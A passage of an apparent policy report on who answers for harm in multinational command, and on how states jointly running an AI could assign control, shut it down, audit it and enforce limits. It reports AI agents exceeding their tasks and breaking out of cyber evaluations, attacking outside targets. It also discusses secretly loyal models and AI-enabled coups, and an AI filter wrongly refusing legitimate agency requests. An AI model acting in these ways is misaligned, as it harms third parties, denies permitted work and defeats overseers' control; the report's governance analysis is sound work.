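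Hanan had complained about the investigation, so the result did not depend on whether the strike was the act of Germany, NATO or the UN. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) found the Court's approval of the investigation unconvincing. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which had supported Hanan, was also disappointed, but in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) it welcomed the finding that Germany had to investigate to the Convention's standards. Since NATO members do not transfer criminal jurisdiction along with operational control, many European governments would have the same duty after a suspicious death.

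In a later case, the District Court of The Hague ruled in November 2022 that the Netherlands was liable for bombing a walled residential compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The state was liable even though its forces were serving in ISAF, which NATO commanded. The judges found that the state had not adequately justified treating the compound as a military target. As a first-instance ruling, the decision carries less weight than the Dutch Supreme Court's Srebrenica judgments.

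### One order, five questions

Suppose Denmark has given NATO operational control of a battalion in a force that the Security Council has authorised.

1. The NATO commander orders the battalion to detain a man he suspects of planning attacks.
2. A Danish caveat requires consultation, so the battalion commander calls Copenhagen, and the defence ministry approves.
3. Danish soldiers hold the man in a camp that only they run. He never sees a judge, and dies there after five months.

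| Approach | Facts that matter most | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate authority (*Behrami*) | The Security Council authorised the force, limited its mandate and received reports | The UN |
| Effective control (Article 7) | NATO ordered the arrest, while Denmark approved it and ran the camp | Denmark for the treatment in the camp, perhaps both for the arrest |
| Either kind of control (*Al-Jedda*) | Danish troops alone ran the camp | Denmark, unless the court sees the force as another KFOR |
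| Power to prevent (the Dutch appeal ruling) | Copenhagen knew about the arrest and could have refused | Denmark, and possibly NATO too |
| Duty to investigate (*Hanan*) | Denmark alone could prosecute its soldiers | Denmark must investigate the death, whoever is responsible for it |

Now suppose the battalion handed the man to a camp run by NATO staff and never called Copenhagen. Under the effective control test, NATO would likely answer for the detention. A lawyer for the man's family could still argue that Denmark had the power to prevent the handover, but would need to show that Danish officers knew what was likely to happen. Under *Behrami*, the UN would answer in both versions, even though different people ran the camp and made the decisions.

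Effective control is the better test for that reason, but it gives governments a reason to drop their caveats. A government that insists on approving each arrest also takes on more responsibility for the arrests it approves. To protect itself in court, the government might give NATO a freer hand, which would help the commander but leave the government with less say over how its soldiers behave.

### If a shared AI caused the harm

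No court has ruled on harm caused by an AI that several states govern together. Suppose five states set up an organisation to run such an AI. A ministry in one of the states asks an instance of it to look for weaknesses in that state's electricity grid. The instance also breaks into the grid of a neighbouring country outside the group and cuts power to a hospital.

Under the effective control test, a court would first ask who wrote the task. If the ministry wrote it and the organisation only supplied the computers, the ministry's state would probably be responsible. If the organisation's staff approved or rewrote the task, the organisation might be responsible too. The court would need a reliable record of the instructions.

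The ministry might object that it never told the AI to enter another country's grid, but states, like organisations under Article 8, answer for officials who exceed their instructions. It is less clear whether this rule covers software. The Commission's definition of an organisation's "agent" includes entities as well as people, but its commentary does not mention AI. A court could instead treat the model as equipment and examine what the officials using it did or failed to do.

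It would then ask who could have stopped the instance. The host state could perhaps have cut the power to the data centre, and the organisation's operators could have shut the instance down. If all five governments could order a shutdown, each might face a claim under the Dutch approach. But a right to stop the AI would be of little use if the attack took two minutes and nobody was watching. The relevant facts would be who received a warning, how much time they had and whether their order would have worked.

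Training is the hardest part to fit into these tests. A developer who trained the model a year earlier did not control this particular attack, just as a drill sergeant does not control a soldier's later decisions. But if training had left the model prone to ignore limits, the ministry could have written a careful task and still caused the harm. The neighbour might have a better claim that the organisation released the model without adequate testing, since international law can also treat a failure to act as wrongful, but it would have to show that the organisation had a duty to test the model. Under *Behrami*, a court would set these questions aside and look to the body with final authority over the project, which might be the organisation's governing council.

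If that organisation had immunity and was not a party to any human rights treaty, the patients could end up in the Behrami family's position. The five states could reduce that risk by adapting the UN's model agreement. The organisation would pay the victims first, then recover the money from a member that wrote a reckless task or ignored a warning. For harm that came from training, there might be no single member to recover the money from, and all five would have to share the cost.

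## Assigning the same layers to a jointly built AI

Before the five states could share the cost of compensating the hospital's patients, they would have to agree which of them could give the AI tasks, retrain it or shut it down. A treaty drafter could use NATO's degrees of authority, which rank such powers from broadest to narrowest.

Existing proposals draw on models other than NATO. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws on the organisation that ran the first global satellite network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws on arms control treaties. This report infers the mapping below from NATO's definitions, not from any of these proposals.

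### What each degree would cover

| Degree | Authority over a force | Equivalent for a shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Everything, including administration and discipline | Keeping the weights, training the model, writing its rules of behaviour, making copies and shutting it down everywhere |
| OPCOM | Assigning missions, deploying and regrouping units | Setting missions and moving computing capacity between them |
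| OPCON | Directing a force in specific missions, within limits | Directing a stated number of instances for a stated purpose and period |
| TACOM | Assigning tasks within a mission | Giving an instance a single task within that purpose |
| TACON | Directing local movements | Giving detailed instructions, such as which server to work on and when to stop |
| ADCON | Personnel, supply and services | Running the data centre: electricity, cooling, repairs and staff |

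Suppose the members of a joint AI project let the Dutch cyber security agency use part of it. The terms might be:

- **Capacity:** up to 300 instances at once.
- **Degree:** operational control.
- **Purpose:** finding security flaws in hospital software.
- **Access:** copies of the software on a closed test network, with no internet connection.
- **End:** 30 June.

The agency could move 50 instances from one hospital's software to another's without asking anyone, but it could not use them on a bank's software or keep them into July. It could give a hospital's own security team tactical command of a few instances. The team could then have one test the appointments system, but it would have to stay within the agency's terms.

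With operational command, the agency could also have given the instances a new mission, such as checking the electricity grid, and taken computing capacity from medical research for it. Few governments would want another member's agency to have that power. It would more naturally belong to a joint operator that, like SACEUR, works for all the members.

Instances vary more in size than battalions do. One instance may answer a short question and stop, while another runs for days and starts more instances to help it. The terms would therefore need to limit computing time as well as the number of instances, and both limits would have to include any instances that the original ones start.

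OPCON also requires a commander to keep a force's structure intact, and a treaty could usefully copy that rule. An instance may run alongside a second model that checks its output, or with staff who review its riskier actions. Removing those checks to save time would be like sending infantry forward without the artillery that protects it.

Full command is harder to apply to a jointly built AI. A single government has full command of a battalion, but a treaty could split the equivalent powers over an AI among several holders. For example, it might keep the weights in one state's data centre, have a council approve training, let a separate committee write the rules of behaviour and give every member an emergency stop. A clause giving somebody "full command" of the AI would not make clear which of these powers it covered.

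A member might want to retrain the model for its own language or military terminology and regard that as ordinary use. But even brief retraining can weaken a model's refusals, and it produces a new set of weights that somebody has to guard. The member could often get much of what it wants by supplying documents and instructions with each task, which fits within operational control because it leaves the weights unchanged.

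Administrative control carries more risk when it covers an AI than when it covers troops. Troops cannot be copied, but a technician who repairs the servers might be able to copy the model's weights, and whoever controls the electricity can turn the model off. The state that hosts the data centre therefore has some of the practical power of full command, regardless of what the treaty allows.

Soldiers can usually tell when an officer exceeds his authority, because they know his position and their own mission. An AI typically receives both new missions and minor instructions as text, so unless something checks the sender's authority, it may treat an unauthorised mission as an ordinary task.

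### Lending capacity and lending weights

Governments could divide computing capacity much as they divide battalions. If ten members each had a tenth of a data centre's chips, one could lend half its share to another member for a month and then take it back. The lender would have less capacity during that month, and the data centre's operator could confirm that the loan had ended.

Unlike a government that lends a battalion, one that gives an ally a copy of the model's weights still has the model at home. When the loan ends, the ally can delete its copy, but it would struggle to prove that it had not made another. The right of recall, which makes governments willing to transfer forces to NATO, would therefore protect a government that lends computing capacity but not one that lends weights.

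One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suspected that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and thought this could make a joint project undesirable.

Members cannot divide training either. Suppose Poland wants the model to help plan artillery fire and Belgium does not. A training run that teaches the skill changes the model for everyone who uses that version. The two governments could keep separate versions, but the project would then have two sets of weights to test and protect. They could also train one model and attach a caveat to Belgium's capacity, so that no instance running on it accepts artillery tasks, but Belgium would still have helped pay for a model that can plan artillery fire.

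A country that hosts another member's share of the chips can cut off that member's access to them. A member with its chips at home can keep running the model during a dispute, but only if it also has the weights there. Each member that secures its computing supply this way therefore adds another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty, proposes a partial solution. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Six of the nine founders (two-thirds) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would stop one government from opening a stored copy alone. But the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, and whoever controls that data centre might then be able to copy them.

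### Three ways to share control

The members could hold national allotments, put a council in charge, or leave custody to the host state.

| Design | Who holds the weights and trains the model | Who assigns tasks | What a departing member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| National allotments | A custodian that all members accept | Each member within its share, and a joint operator for the capacity that members lend it | Any chips it owns |
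| Council command | The council, through its staff | The council, and members to which it lends capacity | Whatever the treaty promises to repay |
| Host custody | The host state | The host, and members to which it grants use | The results it has already received |

**National allotments** come closest to transfer of authority. A member uses its share of the capacity for its own purposes and lends some to a joint operator when the group wants to act together, such as in response to a cyberattack. The lender sets a purpose and an end date. If its parliament objects, it can take the capacity back without stopping anyone else.

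Allotments work best when members have different needs and one member's use does little harm to the others, as with the shared C-17 transport aircraft. Their main weakness is that a powerful AI can do great harm. If one member used its allotment to attack a foreign power grid, the victim might retaliate against the whole group. Common rules would reduce that danger, but the members would have to agree on them and on who changes them. Allotments also do not settle who trains the next model.

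**Council command** would settle that question. The council would own the model, approve its training and lend capacity to members on terms it could revoke. Authority would start with the council and pass to the nations, the reverse of a NATO transfer.

The best argument for a council is that training and copying affect everyone, so everyone should have a say in them. A member could not quietly retrain the model for its own purposes, and a small state would have a formal voice that it would lack as a customer. The weakness is the voting rule, which the governments behind the Multilateral Force never settled. Giving every member a veto would let one government stop the project from training a safer model or responding to an attack, while majority voting could leave a member paying for a use it opposed. A council also has no territory, so it would depend on a host government to carry out its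 decisions, including decisions against that government.

**Host custody** resembles nuclear sharing. It makes responsibility clearest in an emergency, because one government knows where the weights are, guards them and can shut the model down without calling a meeting. Keeping fewer copies in fewer places also reduces the opportunities for theft.

But a host can cut off an ally over an unrelated quarrel, and it might retrain or copy the model without telling the others. If the host left the project and kept the weights, its former partners would have paid for a model that only the host controlled. Partners should accept host custody only if they have other leverage over the host, such as supplying machines or chips it cannot easily replace.

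A treaty can combine the designs. Members of similar size would probably do best with a council that decides on training, copying and the rules of behaviour, and national allotments for everyday use. They would then vote mainly on matters that affect all of them, and the Netherlands could use the AI to check its hospital software without Belgium's permission. If one state supplied most of the money and chips, it would probably insist on custody of the weights or a majority of the votes. The others would then have to decide whether to take part with less influence.

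### Training and tasking in existing proposals

The published proposals cover who may train an AI in much more detail than who may task it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Members would ban anyone else from training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The facility would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, and members would share the benefits equitably. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also called for MAGIC, envisaged innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined it was safe.

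Hausenloy and colleagues did not set a voting rule or name a body to assign tasks. They came closest in a footnote about a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. The omission is understandable because they aimed to stop companies from racing to build dangerous systems. But a monopoly makes tasking more important, because a member that lost an argument over the model's use would have no other advanced AI to turn to.

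Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence, so it restrains AI development rather than setting up a project to build AI. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each country could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve in writing before training began, and either could refuse or require changes.

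These vetoes go further than a red card, which binds only the forces of the government that uses it. Such broad vetoes suit an agreement meant to hold AI back, because the training does not happen if the two governments disagree. In a joint project, the same rule could leave members paying for a model that they could not update. The agreement's emergency power would transfer more easily. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A joint operator with similar powers could tighten a model's limits at once without gaining permanent control of them.

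*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone and proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts. The board's main powers would be to approve or reject the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and to decide which research purposes staff could use a finished model for. For example, it might allow safety research but not work to speed up the development of more capable models. The board would also have to approve any extension of the model's access to data or other systems.

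Approval by purpose is close to operational control. But the board would judge only whether a use was technically safe, and other parts of the government would decide on the AI's strategic use. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that the two decisions are not sharply separate, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk a board accepts. A joint project could still divide them by having experts from all the members assess whether the model was likely to escape its limits, while governments argued separately over whether to use it against a particular adversary. Her design does not help with that second argument, because all the officials in her project would answer to the same President.

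### Votes in the 2026 draft treaty

Forethought's 2026 plan gives more detail, though Forethought presented it as work in progress and expected many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on ownership, with the United States holding 52 per cent and the other eight founders sharing 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would not get votes.

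Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on its written rules of behaviour, deploying a model and releasing its weights. One of the limits on its rules would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country. By contrast, soldiers in a military contingent are loyal to their own government, which is why it can recall them.

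If the reserved shares carry no votes yet, the two-thirds rule could work in opposite ways before anyone has bought the remaining shares.

- If the treaty counts two-thirds of all the shares, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, which is barely enough. Almost any one of them could block a major decision.
- If it counts only the founders' votes, the United States has 52 out of 67, or about 78 per cent. It could make every major decision alone.

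The plan's summary guards against the second outcome by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this requirement. A government negotiating from the draft should ask to restore it, since without it the other eight founders might have no formal check on American control of the weights.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based the plan, had a more precise rule. Its 1964 agreements gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes at first and never less than 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so some European governments had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if members were deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply that share, so Europe could delay a launch but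 not block it for good. In practice, according to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary. Permanent ones took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Under the 2026 draft, permanent arrangements are similarly due within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By AGI, Forethought means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Waiting was reasonable for satellites because Europe expected to catch up. It is riskier for AI because the United States would have less reason to give up votes if it gained a large lead in the meantime, a possibility that Forethought raised in its 2025 report.

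In NATO's terms, the plan would give the United States something close to operational command, because it could decide most questions about missions and capacity alone. The founders would share full command under the two-thirds rule. The draft treaty lists profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips among the benefits for members, but no share of the AI's running capacity. A government that wanted 300 instances for its hospitals would have to buy access or persuade the Americans. A drafter could fix this by reserving part of the capacity for national allotments, without changing the voting rules.

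### Who could stop the AI

Both Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse would let more people stop an AI than start one. Under the 2026 plan, half the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, mainly to guard against the United States taking over the machines. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could stop a data centre in Texas that was running other members' work.

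That power makes sense against a takeover, but it is too broad for an ordinary disagreement. A member could threaten to use it in a trade dispute, or shut down medical research because it objected to one military task. Members could limit the damage by having one stop for a member's own instances, like a red card, and another for the whole system.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers a sensible way to control the second kind. In her project, a junior engineer who saw signs of danger could halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. The President could also order an immediate halt. In a joint project, any member might be able to stop the system for a few hours, but keeping it off longer would require a vote. The initial halt would have to last long enough for the other members to examine the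 evidence.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a veto for people outside government. Research institutions could block the transfer or deployment of their work when they find a credible risk of military misuse, and the communities most exposed to the harm would have binding votes. A university that helped build a joint AI could then block a military use that every member government wanted. States are unlikely to accept that for a model they pay for, although they might for research they borrow.

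### Who may task NATO's Maven system

NATO already uses a shared AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, though it bought the system from a company. The system combines information from satellites, radars and other sensors to help commanders follow a battle and choose targets, and its tools include large language models. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its announcement *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). A SHAPE spokesperson told Janes that NATO members had agreed to buy the system without a competition.

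The announcement assigns Maven to Allied Command Operations, which SACEUR leads, but contains no rule on who may task it. Authority to use it presumably follows the ordinary Allied chain of command. Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reported that NATO had deployed Maven across Allied Command Operations and that a special task force at SHAPE was helping to introduce it. In June 2026, Maven received full authorisation for exercises and missions, according to Janes. A member government that wanted Maven to analyse its own border would probably have to ask SACEUR's staff, much as it would for an AWACS flight.

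NATO has less control over how Maven develops. Palantir's engineers build it with NATO's programmers and analysts. The AI models inside it can come from several suppliers, including Mistral of France and Meta of the United States, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026). NATO therefore has something like operational command of Maven, while companies train the models and hold much of what would count as full command.

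Members' main protection is control over their own data. When Maven reached full technical capability, a senior NATO official spoke of sharing data "while respecting national sovereignty" (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described access controls within the platform itself. Without them, anyone who got past the outer barrier could see everything. A rule that hides German intelligence from some users works much like a caveat, except that the software can apply it automatically to every request.

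In October 2026 Palantir tried to reassure European governments about the power to shut Maven down. Louis Mosley, who runs its business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off remotely. He also said that customers could run it without Palantir's staff, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Exame pointed out that this was the company's assurance and not an independent technical finding.

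Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he considered it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Even if Mosley is right about the switch, a supplier can put pressure on a customer by withholding improvements, and a military AI that stops improving soon becomes less useful. States that trained their own model together would avoid depending on a company in this way, but each could depend similarly on whichever partner controlled the next training run.

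## Making the limits on a shared AI hold

A government can enforce its conditions on how its troops are used because they serve in separate units, under officers loyal to it, and it pays them. States sharing an AI would need substitutes for these means of enforcement. A 2026 dispute between the American company Anthropic and the US defence department gave an early indication of how little a written condition achieves without them.

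### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic attached conditions to that use, much as governments attach caveats to their troops. By January 2026, its policy for the defence department permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI kills without a person deciding on each attack.

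Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these conditions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. The government version had only a monitor that scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company also could not read the department's instructions to Claude, alter a model it had delivered or shut it down. If the department had broken the conditions, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak.

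In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing laws were not written with AI surveillance in mind. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

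In April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the President and the department, not a tech company, according to MeriTalk. In NATO's usage, operational control usually comes with limits on what it can be used for. Anthropic was asking for roughly that kind of limit, while the department wanted something closer to full command.

The department also objected that an officer under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. However, the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

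On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and held that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change the model's design to prevent it from doing national security work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges also worried that over-constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

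On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

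The two decisions deal partly with different stages, so they may conflict less than they seem to. The California court looked closely at the copy the department already had, which Anthropic had no access to. The appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic might build into Claude's design. States that jointly built an AI would face both problems. A member running its own copy could ignore the treaty's conditions, and a member that controlled training could secretly add new ones.

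### Six ways to enforce a treaty

| Means | Who could defeat it | Would the other members notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | A technician at the data centre, or an intelligence service | Perhaps never, because the original stays in place |
| Location of the computers | The host government, by taking over the site | At once, but too late to prevent it |
| Approval of retraining | Anyone with a copy of the weights and some spare chips | Yes for the shared version, probably not for a private copy |
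| Task logs open to all members | The operator, by omitting tasks, or a member, by disguising them | Often, if somebody checks the logs against the chips |
| Mixed staff | The host, by giving its own people the important jobs | Yes, if the staff understand what they see and can report it |
| Power to cut off capacity | A member with its own chips and weights | They would know the cut-off had failed only if they could see those chips |

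**Custody of the weights.** A data centre can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second, sending out a full copy would take more than eleven days, which gives the guards a fair chance of noticing. A technician could also carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized disk, so the site would need searches and locked server cabinets. The treaty could also divide authorisation among several key-holders, as in Forethought's plan.

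**Location of the computers.** Some governments pay to keep the computers in their own country. Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven system on 27 November 2026, and its defence minister said the country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* pointed out that nobody had independently checked this, and that the location of the servers does not determine who updates the software. In a joint project, the member hosting the computers would be best able to get round the other five limits, so the other members should design those limits mainly to constrain the host.

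**Approval of retraining.** Inspectors can check whether a model is the approved one by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code derived from all the weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. The inspectors would need their own trusted equipment, because a host could show them the approved model's fingerprint while running a different model.

Members would also have to test the approved model, because a fingerprint does not show whether it behaves well. The defence department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before approving it for use, and each version had to replace the old one completely. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. Each member of a joint AI could likewise insist on testing and approving a new version before it ran on that member's capacity.

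Private copies are harder to detect. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. These reports should reveal a large training run inside the project, but they would miss a member that stole the weights and retrained them over a weekend on a few of its own chips.

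The operator can make the task log hard to alter by putting a fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. To find tasks that nobody logged, members can compare the log with the meters on the machines. If the meters show 10,000 chip-hours in a week and the logged tasks account for 9,200, somebody has to explain the other 800. The explanation may be innocent, such as maintenance or testing.

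Intelligence agencies will not want allies to read the tasks they give the AI. One compromise is to show every member the time, size and category of each task, and let a small audit team from several states open the full text. A member could still split a prohibited job into harmless-looking pieces and submit them over several weeks. The auditors would notice this only if they read the pieces together.

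**Mixed staff.** Engineers from several countries, working the same shifts, are most likely to notice an unexplained copy or a changed setting. They need a safe way to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, with a representative who speaks for complainants so that they stay anonymous. She also wants stronger whistleblower protection under American law. In a joint project, the host would have to promise not to prosecute foreign engineers for telling their own governments what they had seen.

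Staff from several countries protect the members less as the AI takes over more of the work. If the host's engineers use instances of the model to run the data centre at night, there may be nobody from another country present.

**Cutting off capacity.** Members that rely on a system will hesitate to switch it off, even after deciding to. Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude, but the department took more than five weeks longer. Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was part of Maven. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said the department was still using the model for operations against Iran shortly before it announced on 5 October that it had stopped.

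The same dependence would weaken a threat to cut off another member. If the Dutch health service relied on the joint AI, cutting off the Netherlands to punish its cyber agency would hurt patients first. A threat to cut off only the agency's instances would be easier to carry out and so more believable. Members could also practise working without the AI for a day, which would show them how dependent they had become.

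The worst breach, secretly copying the model, is likely to be the hardest to notice. Members would see a host government take over a data centre, but they might discover a secret copy only from indirect signs, such as chips the host could not account for, engineers who moved to unexplained jobs, or another system that made the same unusual mistakes as the joint model.

### When the model exceeds its task

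The six means restrain governments and staff, but the model must also stay within its assigned task. Several results from 2026 show that advanced systems do not always do this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures probably overstate what ordinary users would see, because ordinary users have the safeguards. But the newer, more capable model exceeded its limits far more often, so members could not assume that each upgrade would make their AI more obedient.

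OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Some AI systems have broken out of tests and caused real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

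These cases come from cyber testing, where developers give a model hacking tools and a difficult goal, so they do not measure how often a model would exceed its limits while sorting hospital records. They are more worrying for military and intelligence work, which may combine similar tools with similar goals. A commander can court-martial a soldier who exceeds his orders, which helps deter other soldiers. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but they cannot count on the threat of punishment to deter it.

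### The case for limits in software

An AI could still arguably be easier to restrain than an army. When Germany confined its troops to northern Afghanistan, it relied on officers to know the rule and obey it under pressure. Engineers can give an instance of an AI access to one closed test network and no connection to anything else. The instance then cannot reach a bank's computers, whatever its user asks and whatever goals it has, unless it finds a flaw in the barrier. The barrier also works at all hours, and a general's arguments have no effect on it.

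Software could also make undeclared caveats rarer, because somebody has to write a limit down before the system can apply it. A planner could submit a harmless trial request months before an operation to see whether the system would accept it.

The argument works best for limits that a machine can check, such as which network an instance may use, for how long and with how many chips. It is much weaker for limits that require judgement, such as limits on the purpose of a task. A filter can block access to a database of telephone records, but it cannot easily detect when a series of lawful searches has become mass surveillance.

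Filters also block legitimate requests by mistake. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. A wrong refusal delays a disease researcher but could get a soldier killed, so the appeals court's concern about over-constrained models deserves serious attention, even from people who think Anthropic was right.

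Somebody must also be able to change the filter, and that person can remove it without meeting the objection a commander might face if he told a Norwegian pilot to ignore a Norwegian caveat. Members should therefore require the same approval for changing a filter as for retraining the model, and record both in the log. With those rules, software would probably enforce simple limits better than military orders do, but governments would still have to rely on people to enforce the difficult ones.

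### Hidden loyalty

Allied commanders know which government a soldier serves, but they may not know whose interests a model will favour, because training can give it tendencies that do not show in ordinary use.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) considered the most extreme version of this risk in *AI-enabled coups*. The leaders of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots with this hidden loyalty might pass every security test, enter service and later help those leaders seize power. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators have so far relied on other people to stay in power, and those people can refuse. If AI systems replaced enough of them, a small group would no longer need their consent.

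In a joint project, a partner would be more likely to seek an advantage over its allies than to attempt a coup. Suppose the host secretly trained the model to leave a few security flaws out of its reports whenever it examined another member's software. The Dutch hospitals might get a useful list of nine flaws that omitted a tenth. If they later found the tenth, they would probably take the omission for an ordinary mistake.

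Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing advanced AI among several parties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. A joint project would help with sharing, since officials from several countries could watch the training. But it might leave its members with only one supplier. A government could keep a second model from an independent supplier and have both check the same hospital software for flaws. If the joint model repeatedly missed flaws that the second one found, but only in certain countries' systems, the government would have reason to investigate.

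Audits can uncover a model's hidden aims, at least in favourable conditions. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are a very small sample, and a state with a large budget might hide a loyalty more carefully. Still, the result gives members a reason to demand that their auditors have access to both the weights and the training data. The auditors should work at the data centre, since sending the weights to every member would create the copies that the treaty was meant to prevent.

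### Approving tasks in advance

Members would also have to decide fast enough to limit the damage. A council that works by consensus may take hours or days, while hundreds of AI instances can do a great deal of damage in a few minutes.

Better communication would help only a little. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC only had to deliver a warning within one government. After receiving a warning, several governments would still have to consult their lawyers, talk to one another and agree.

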